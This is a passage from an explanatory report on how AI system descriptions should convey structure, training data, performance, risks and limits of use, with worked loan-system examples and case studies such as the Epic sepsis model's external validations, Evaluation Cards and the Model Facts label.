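The main limitation is that the chart covers only the most probable path, which may not be very probable. If each transition on the eight-state path had a probability of 0.8, the robots would follow the whole path in only about 21% of runs. The researchers also summarised a team of five robots whose most probable path had 24 states, which the robots would follow in fewer than 1% of runs at the same probability per transition. The chart could be right more often than this because other paths may lead to the same chart, but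 readers cannot know how often it is right unless the developers tell them.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) partly fixed this. The robots in the study act independently and see only their immediate surroundings, so the order of some tasks varies. The new summaries state which tasks must come before others and leave the rest of the order open. In the user study, each summary showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs and how often each occurred. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they saw each robot's most likely sequence side by side. One likely reason is that combining each robot's most likely sequence may not show what the team is most likely to do.

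Some behaviour is too varied for any short summary. With nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so no plan was more common than any other. The researchers also generate answers to questions such as "When do these robots do this task?", using "may" for uncertain conditions. In their largest warehouse test, the answer contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which is accurate but would hardly help a warehouse manager.

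*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers alternatives to describing a typical run. Some summaries show a few sequences chosen to reveal an agent's strengths and weaknesses, and others list critical states, where the situation strongly affects what the agent does. For a certifier, a summary of weaknesses is probably more useful than the most probable path, since accidents tend to happen in unusual runs.

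### How much detail helps

All of these summaries omit or simplify parts of the system. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish soundness, the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), from completeness, the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Describing a complex model with a simpler surrogate tree reduces soundness, and leaving out the lending rules reduces completeness.

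*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, uses "completeness" more narrowly, to mean how far an explanation generalises. One measure is the share of cases it applies to. Suppose the bank states that its system refuses anyone who earns less than $10,000 a year. If this is always true but applies to only 30 of 1,000 applicants, the statement is perfectly sound and 3% complete.

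To find out which quality matters more to readers, Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight songs from the music recommender, with a paper explanation of why the system had chosen each one. For some groups, the explanation described the real set of 100 decision trees. For others, it described a surrogate, either a single tree or a tree with only one question. The groups with high completeness also received a one-page overview of the whole process. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. The researchers then scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on their correct and incorrect statements.

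| Soundness | Completeness | Sheet on each song | Overview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The real trees | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium | Medium | One imitation tree | No | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | The real trees | No | Some of the worst scores |
| Low | High | A tree with one question | Yes | Second-best average, but the three lowest trust ratings |

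The fullest explanations worked best, although the researchers had expected them to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, and people were confused when they got detail about one step without an overview of the others. But when soundness was low, people trusted the explanations less. Those who saw the tree with one question found it implausible that the system kept choosing songs by loudness alone.

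These results are only suggestive because each group had just four or five members. The researchers also varied completeness in several ways at once, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the overview. The participants had set aside up to two hours for the study, and a busy loan clerk would not read as patiently.

Still, the study suggests that if a description has to be short, it is probably better to cut detail within a step than to leave a step out, and to say where the text simplifies. It also helps to say what the system does not use. Every participant had a complete list of the recommender's inputs, yet each at some point assumed it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Similarly, loan applicants may assume a bank's system reads their social media unless the bank says it does not.

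Participants consulted the sheets about particular songs and artists far more often than the general ones, but half of those who referred to the overview correctly described how the system made its recommendations, a higher share than for any other sheet. A good description would therefore pair the general account with a worked example, such as one application that passes through every step. Winikoff and colleagues similarly call for global explanations that use local ones as illustrations.

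### What can developers say about a large neural network?

The developers of a large language model know its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), how many parameters it has, how they trained it, and what arithmetic turns text into a prediction of the next word. But they only partly understand what the model has learned to do with that arithmetic. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of the company's interpretability research, still introduced large language models with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

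Techniques for explaining smaller models help only a little with language models. Permutation importance requires a fixed set of inputs to shuffle, which ordinary text doesn't have. A decision tree can imitate a language model on a narrow task, such as sorting complaints into urgent and routine, but not on a task like writing a reply.

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's computation directly, partly by looking for circuits, small groups of connected parts that carry out a particular task. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (late 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most connections had a strength of zero, so each neuron was linked to only a few others. They then removed everything not needed for a given task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, connected by a few links that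 people could understand.

However, these models were specially trained, and the researchers designed the tasks by hand. Their summary for other researchers, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes their results on an existing, densely connected model as preliminary. A fully interpretable model of even moderate size was still a goal.

In ordinary models, a single neuron need not correspond to a single concept, so many researchers first translate a network's activity into more readable units using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. But the translation is a learned approximation, so a description based on it may not be fully sound. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a computation as compactly with the neurons in one type of layer as with the translated units.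 They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through those neurons. Skipping the translation could remove one source of error from the description. But tracing the circuit for one behaviour is still far from describing the whole model.

Some researchers have chosen more limited goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained how his team had moved towards work it can test on tasks related to current safety problems. Success at such tasks could make models safer without explaining in general how they work.

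For now, an adequate description of a large language model has to separate what the developers designed, what they have measured and what they don't know. They can state the architecture as fact, and they can be exact about the software around the model, including its filters, permissions and logs. They can report that the model declined 97% of requests for a certain kind of harmful information in a test, and add that they cannot say exactly how it recognises such requests. If they used their policy only during training, they should not write that the model "checks each request against our policy". That sentence is easy to understand but unsound, because the model performs no such step when it runs.

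### Training data

Much of what a trained system does comes from its data, so a description of structure and process is incomplete without it. The best-known guide to describing data is by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups, which could apply to the bank's loan records as follows:

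| Group | What the questions cover | Possible answer for the loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the data exists, who created it and who paid | The bank kept the records to manage its loans, not to train a model |
| Composition | What each record represents, how many there are, which groups appear and what is missing | 60,000 loans, without any applicants whom the bank refused |
| Collection process | How and when the data was gathered, and whether people agreed | Application forms from 2018 to 2023 |
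| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data | The developers removed incomplete records but kept a copy |
| Uses | Which tasks the data suits and which it does not | Unsuitable for assessing self-employed applicants |
| Distribution | Who may receive the data, and on what terms | The bank's own staff only |
| Maintenance | Who corrects and updates the data | Nobody has added loans since 2023 |

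Gebru and colleagues state that the datasheet questions are not a checklist, and they worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. A datasheet therefore complements the Global Explanation Checklist well, because the checklist's data boxes require little. An assessor could read a datasheet before ticking them. However, a datasheet does not prove what the data contains, as its designers acknowledge.

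Wording and order affect what people disclose. When Gebru and colleagues tried early versions of their questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones. For example, a company has to say whether it told people that it was collecting their data, rather than judge whether it obeyed privacy law.

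A description should give figures for how the data was selected and cleaned, because removing a small share of all records can remove a large share of one group's records. Suppose the bank started with 66,000 loans and removed 6,000 incomplete records, or about 9%. If 4,000 of the original borrowers were under 25, and 2,000 of the removed records were theirs, the cleaning removed half of the model's examples of young borrowers. A description that said only "We removed incomplete records" would not show this.

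Filling in missing values can do as much damage as removing records. If the developers replace every missing income with the most common one, the model learns from incomes that those people never reported. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording in the datasheet why the developers filled in the values instead of deleting the records, and what the filled-in values mean. Otherwise the next user has to work this out from technical records.

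People who publish data say more about what it contains than about how they made it. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, which first appeared in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites. Ninety pages gave the number of records, but only 39 described sampling, cleaning or labelling, 19 gave the period of collection, and two listed unsuitable uses. What publishers reported depended heavily on the form each website provided. Nearly all datasets on two of the sites had links to papers or systems that used them, while none did on the other two. Adding a field to a standard form may therefore be an easy way to get better descriptions.

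The datasets behind large language models are harder to describe because they combine many sources, including text from other models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, has adapted the questions for these datasets. It asks about the size of the data, the mix of subject areas, and how and why the developer filtered it. It also asks for the purpose of AI-generated data, the instructions to people who wrote examples, and how users learn that their own activity has become training data. Few developers provide all this, even though the law now requires some disclosure. *MÖVE* (2026), a comparison of language models for the German public sector, found that information on training data was poor for almost all of them.

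Even with an excellent datasheet, the deployer has to check whether the data fits the place where the system will be used. Gebru and colleagues warn that a model is unlikely to work well where conditions differ from those in its training data, but a dataset's creators cannot foresee every place where someone will use it. If borrowers under 25 make up 3% of a bank's training data but 30% of the applicants at a new branch near a university, the bank should test the system on young applicants before the branch relies on it.

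## How should it report performance?

The bank's document, in the constructed example above, gave only one performance figure, which was too little for the certifier. A performance statement needs six parts, which the bank could complete from the same test on 5,000 past loans:

| Part | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag applicants who will miss three payments in a row within a year |
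| Population and setting | 5,000 loans to salaried customers in 2024, none of them in the training data; 400 of the borrowers (8%) did not repay |
| Measure | The system flagged 240 of the 400 who did not repay, and 760 of the 4,600 who did |
| Comparison | The bank's old credit score, set to flag the same number of people, caught 200 of the 400 |
| Uncertainty | The system probably catches between 55% and 65% of such borrowers |
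| Subgroups | The same figures by age, sex and region, with the number of borrowers in each group |

Each part affects how a reader should interpret the others. Catching 60% of bad loans is an improvement if the old method caught 50%, even though 60% sounds poor on its own. If the bank counted a single missed payment as a failure to repay, every figure in the table would change.

The population also leaves out the kind of applicant the bank has always refused. The bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so no measure can show how the system treats those applicants.

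### Why one accuracy figure does not carry over

For a system that raises alarms, three measures matter most:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom the system raises an alarm.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it raises none.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right.

Developers can measure sensitivity and specificity in a laboratory, but the person who receives the alarms mostly notices the positive predictive value. That depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 10,000 people in each of two places:

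| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 160 | 1,600 |
| People without the condition | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 980 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 ÷ 1,140 = 14% | 1,600 ÷ 2,400 = 67% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 88.0% |

The system is the same in both columns, but two in three of its alarms are correct in one place and only one in seven in the other. Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly, does not show this difference and is even slightly higher where a smaller share of alarms is correct. At 2% prevalence, a system that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

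With all quantities as fractions, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A single accuracy figure therefore does not carry over to a new setting. If a developer publishes the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence in the test, a deployer can substitute the local prevalence to get a first estimate of accuracy. That estimate may be off because sensitivity and specificity can also change, for example if the new setting has more borderline cases.

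### Uncertainty and subgroups

If a system gets 90 of 100 test cases right, another 100 cases would probably have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the developers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One good method is the Wilson interval, whose limits are:

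(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 correct out of 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000, it narrows to between 88% and 92%.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails in small tests. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, its interval shrinks towards zero width as the score approaches 0% or 100%. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly would get an interval from 100% to 100%, as if it could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval for the same result is 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods for small tests and chose Wilson for answers that are either right or wrong.

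Small numbers are a particular problem for subgroups. Suppose 150 of the bank's 5,000 borrowers were under 25, 20 of those did not repay, and the system flagged 12 of the 20. That is 60%, the same as the overall rate, but the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%. Twenty borrowers are too few to show whether the system works equally well for young people. The bank should print the counts beside the percentages so that readers can see how small the group is.

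The choice of groups depends on who will face the system's decisions and who could be worse off. Combinations of characteristics can matter. Commercial face-analysis products, for example, failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would each have made that failure look smaller. A general assurance that a system is fair cannot replace such figures, because fairness can be measured in many ways. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) puts the number of available measures at more than 70.

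A confidence interval reflects only random variation between samples, so it leaves out errors from testing on the wrong people or using the wrong definition of success, which can be much larger.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical records software, released a model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model gave each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the software alerted staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital had set. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

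Epic's documentation reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this also means a hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect. The review *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends also reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds hospitals use.

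#### The validation of 2021

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test by people outside the company on patients whose data the developers had not used. They used the scores the model had calculated for about 27,700 adults in about 38,500 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

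The model's AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the hospital's own threshold. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Even if staff had responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

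Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because the two sides defined the task differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns to predict what clinicians have already noticed. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since it had measured something different.

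A later study at the same hospital showed how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, evaluated the same model on 77,582 stays and varied only which predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
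| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last row, the model is no better than chance. Its inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so a doctor who ordered them could raise the score and trigger an alert for sepsis she already suspected. Part of the drop may instead be because the records contain less information early in a stay. A reader who saw only "AUROC 0.87" would not have known about the drop or its possible causes.

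#### The company's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It said a higher threshold would give ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The company also rejected the charge of secrecy, because its customers could see the formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures.

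The point about thresholds is partly fair, because each hospital has to choose its own. But the threshold was the one the hospital used, and it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more than the two in three patients it already missed. Changing the threshold would not change the AUROC.

The two sides used the same result as evidence for opposite conclusions. The researchers stressed how little the model had added, because only 7% of all patients with sepsis were people whom it flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic described them as 183 patients whom the model would probably have identified and whom staff might otherwise have missed. Neither description includes the roughly 6,000 false alarms that the model also produced.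 A comparison with existing care should report the extra cases found and the extra alarms together.

Results from other hospitals later supported the Michigan team. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The interval around that average, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below Epic's range. Two of the three studies come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so they are not fully independent. The third covers nine other hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

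#### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now adjust the model using data from their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

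This time the outside tests came closer to the company's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model. To make the results comparable, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

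| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The hospitals' thresholds also differed widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

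The figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or at most 42% of all cases. Wong and colleagues report the exclusion, but a hospital that repeated only the 60% figure would mislead its staff.

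*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston. The software calculated scores but didn't show them to staff, so the alerts could not influence treatment. When the researchers took each patient's highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When they judged predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. Wong's group found a much smaller drop when it judged individual predictions, perhaps because its hospitals had adjusted the model.

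The Boston study also shows why results by subgroup belong in the description:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |
| All patients | 3.3% | 62% | 88% | 0.86 |

The model missed sepsis in about two in three of the young patients who had it, so the overall sensitivity of 62% gives a poor idea of the risk to them. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so the model's sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%, but even the top of that range is well below the overall figure. For patients over 69, the main problem is false alarms, which the model raised for nearly a third of those without sepsis. Results differed much less by sex and race.

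Epic replied to the meta-analysis in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and agreeing that hospitals should validate models locally. The first point is correct, but by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one. A performance figure for "the Epic sepsis model" therefore needs a version number to be meaningful.

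### Models without a single task

A sepsis model has one task, but a general-purpose language model may have many, such as writing code and summarising contracts. Its developers therefore report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A deployer cannot infer a prevalence or population from such a score, or use it to calculate an error rate for its own work.

Even comparing two models on one benchmark is difficult. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense the documents that accompany leading models onto something the size of a trading card. They found that developers often choose different tests. When they choose the same one, they may use different versions of it, give the model different tools, or let it reason for longer. A model that is allowed to run its own code before answering a mathematics question is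 taking an easier test than one that isn't, but a table could list both results under the same name.

Contamination can also inflate a benchmark score. If the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose a model has seen 30 of 100 questions and gets all of those right, but only 42 of the other 70. Its score is 72%, while its success rate on new questions is 60%. A developer should report how it searched the training data for the test questions and, if possible, give a separate score for questions written after training ended.

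Models are also hard to tell apart when their scores are close to 100%. If one model scores 97% on a 500-question test and another scores 98%, they differ by only five questions, and their Wilson intervals (95% to 98% and 96% to 99%) overlap. A few faulty questions could account for the gap. Harder tests separate the models again, but the new scores can't be compared with older models' scores on the original test, as Campsie and colleagues point out.

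### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a large group from universities, companies and nonprofits proposed a standard format for reporting these scores. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. They then built a website that assembles the cards from existing public records, because they expected few developers would fill in another form by hand.

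Each card replaces the usual model, benchmark and score with a path to the exact test. For example, one might read that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH". The card shows that this is its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family.

The card then addresses four questions about the result:

- Could somebody else rerun the test? This requires settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For AI agents, it also requires the plan and limits of the evaluation.
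- How complete is the documentation? The score is the share of 28 fields that contain information, with part marks for partial answers. The fields include what the benchmark is supposed to measure, how it is scored, its intended uses and its known limitations.
- Who reported the result, the developer or somebody independent?
- Do results from different setups or organisations agree to within 5%?

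A summary view puts the answers in plain language for officials and other non-specialists, and a research view lists the missing settings.

Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one of the settings needed for a rerun was missing. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups.

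The findings on reruns and disagreement are probably the most useful. For the 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider tested, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them on average. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sample size. On a test of 100 questions, two honest runs could easily differ by that much.

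The completeness score understates how well the benchmarks are documented. Most of the information about them comes from another project's automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore had no card, and many of its fields may be empty for that reason, even if a paper documented the test carefully. Two fields, which cover advance registration of the test and whether anyone still maintains the benchmark, were empty for every benchmark.

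A high score would not prove much either. Reuel and colleagues describe the measure's limitation as "adequacy not rigor" and set no pass mark. A developer could fill in all 28 fields for a benchmark that is worthless for the reader's purpose, because the model had memorised its questions or because it measures something irrelevant.

A deployer with a specific use can avoid most of these difficulties by running its own test. The online shop whose agent handles complaints could take 300 past complaints, have experienced staff decide the right outcome for each, and let the agent process them without sending any money. The shop could then report how often the agent offered a refund staff would have refused, how often it refused one they would have given, and how both rates compare with those of a new employee. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the shop can repeat the test with the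 same complaints.

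## How should it state risks and limits of use?

A limitation marks where proper use ends, but a risk can arise even in proper use. Every borrower in the bank's performance test was salaried, as the developers intended, yet the system still flagged 760 of the 4,600 who repaid. If the bank had refused everyone the system flagged, it would have turned away about one in six good customers.

An assessor can separate risks from limits of use by imagining that every user obeys every limit. Any harm that could still happen is a risk and needs its own entry. If users are likely to ignore a limit, that is also a risk, and the description should list it.

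Readers also use the two items differently. A certifier decides whether the risks are acceptable, while a clerk checks the limits before each use.

### What a risk entry should contain

A usable entry has six parts. For the loan system, with some further invented figures, it might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The system flags someone who would have repaid, and the bank refuses the loan |
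| Who bears it | The applicant, and people under 25 more often than others |
| Likelihood | 760 of 4,600 good borrowers (17%); among those under 25, 39 of 130 (30%) |
| Severity | Most would borrow elsewhere at a higher rate; some would lose a purchase that depended on the loan |
| What reduces it | A clerk reviews every flagged application |
| What remains | In a trial on the same loans, clerks cleared 300 of the 760, so the bank would still have refused 460 good borrowers (10%) |

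The warning "the system may be biased" is true of almost any system, and it leaves out who is at risk, how often, and what to do about it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, criticise a similar phrase, "may generate harmful content", which developers often use without explaining how they tested the model or which failures they saw.

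Without the last row of the table, a reader might assume that the clerks' review removes the risk. Safeguards can also do harm, so if the clerks also cleared 40 of the 240 flagged borrowers who did not repay, the entry should include that.

The likelihood of a harm needs a clear unit, such as per decision or per year. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 decisions sounds rare, but a system that makes 50,000 decisions a year would cause it about five times a year.

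Specific entries on risks and limits are uncommon. For *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of a section on another card. Some copying is reasonable because a slightly adapted model shares many risks with the original, but a copied section can't cover what the adaptation changed.

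Rao and colleagues also worked with 16 AI developers to identify five requirements for a good risk report: risks specific to the model, a clear structure, a link to real uses, an order of priority, and practical ways to reduce each risk. Their software, which drafts such reports automatically, ranks a risk by how many uses it affects and whether it has already caused a real incident. This ranking is easy to automate, but a harm that threatens only one use and has not happened yet would rank low even if it could kill someone, so a person should still judge severity.

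### Limits that a user can check

Winikoff and colleagues include under limitations both situations where the system is less effective and situations where nobody should use it. A description should say which kind each limit is, because a phrase like "not recommended for young applicants" could mean either. Users need to take extra care in the first kind of situation and use another method in the second.

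A limit is useful only if the user can tell, before relying on the output, whether it applies. Here are three vague limits, rewritten for the bank's clerks:

| Vague limit | Condition to check | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Not suited to non-standard employment" | If the application form shows any self-employed income in the past 12 months, send it to a loan officer without running the system | Must not be used |
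| "May be less accurate for younger people" | If the applicant is under 25, a second clerk assesses the application before seeing the recommendation | Works less well |
| "Performance may change over time" | On the first working day of each month, look up the share of applicants flagged in the previous month. If it is below 15% or above 25%, stop until the developers have retested the system | Must not be used |

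The range in the last row comes from the bank's test, where the system flagged 1,000 of 5,000 borrowers, or 20%. A very different share would suggest that the applicants or the economy had changed. The check is easy to run but incomplete, since the system could still flag 20% of applicants but increasingly pick the wrong ones.

Precise limits exclude some cases that the system would have handled well. An office worker who earned $50 from selling a painting would fail the first condition. The developers could allow a small amount of other income if they have tested the system on such people. With a vague limit, the clerk would have to guess whether the worker is covered, and the developers could call almost any failure "non-standard" afterwards.

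### How developers find the boundaries

The easiest place to look for limits is the training data. If the bank has never lent more than $50,000, its data contains no larger loans, and the developers can set a limit there without running any tests. The system may still work on larger loans, but nobody has grounds to trust it with them.

Developers can then test edge cases, such as an applicant who started her job two weeks ago or is paid in a foreign currency. When a test goes badly, they can improve the system or narrow its intended use. According to University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, missing evidence can also be a reason to narrow use. If developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough under the conditions they have defined, they may have to restrict those conditions further.

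Incidents reveal limits that nobody thought to test, but people may get hurt first. Developers can reduce this harm by studying incidents involving other developers' systems. Rao and colleagues drew on 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems failed or caused harm. Some reports did not name the model, so the researchers could match them only to models of a similar type.

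A future user's question sometimes reveals a limit on how a model should be used. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model, developed by a team at Duke University, that predicted at admission whether a patient would die during the hospital stay. The team wanted doctors to use it to start conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment earlier. At a planning meeting, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

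The harmless-sounding question reminded the team of a 2015 model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Even if the predictions were accurate, a hospital that used them to decide who could manage with less care might have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive.

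*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet on the Duke model. The sheet tells clinicians not to use the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit anyone's treatment.

### The Model Facts label

Sendak and colleagues then developed the fact sheet into a general format, the Model Facts label. It fits on one page and is for clinicians who make decisions with the help of a model. Like the product information for food and drugs, it has a standard set of sections:

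- the model's name, version and locale (the place where the hospital uses it)
- a summary
- how the model calculates its risk score
- validation and performance
- uses and directions
- warnings
- other information, with links to publications

Their example was a label for a model that predicts sepsis. It has four main warnings, which clinicians can check with varying ease:

| Warning | How a reader can check it |
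|---|---|
| Use the model only in settings where somebody has evaluated it | Easily, if the label lists those settings |
| Do not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis | By looking at the patient's record |
| Do not use it in an intensive care unit without further evaluation | At once, from where the patient is |
| Do not let it assign treatment automatically | Mainly a matter for whoever sets up the software |

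The third warning also makes clear that the hospital can change the label's limit on use if someone evaluates the model in intensive care and it does well.

Each hospital that adopts the model needs its own label with local results. This rule is sensible because the Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied so much between hospitals. Sendak and colleagues compare this to the local records doctors check to see which antibiotics still work against bacteria in their area. They also want a committee to approve each label, much as hospital committees already oversee medicines.

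The label covers limitations better than risks. All four warnings concern where or how to use the model, and no main section covers the harm the model can do even when used properly, such as when it misses a case and a doctor feels reassured.

Sendak and colleagues wanted the label to start a discussion, not to be adopted by hospitals immediately. They wrote that the format still needed rigorous testing. Researchers had already tested a similar summary for medicines, the "Drug Facts" box, in several randomised trials. *Accelerating health system innovation*, a later account of Duke University's work, describes Model Facts sheets with the same sections as a normal part of the university's machine-learning projects.

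Sendak and colleagues also left open where clinicians should find the label. The clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* preferred such information inside the software, available whenever they use it.

### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles have the most developed method of stating where a system may operate. They define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", according to the British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The conditions can include geography, weather, time of day and the type of road or traffic. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) organises these conditions into a hierarchy so that companies can describe their domains in the same terms.

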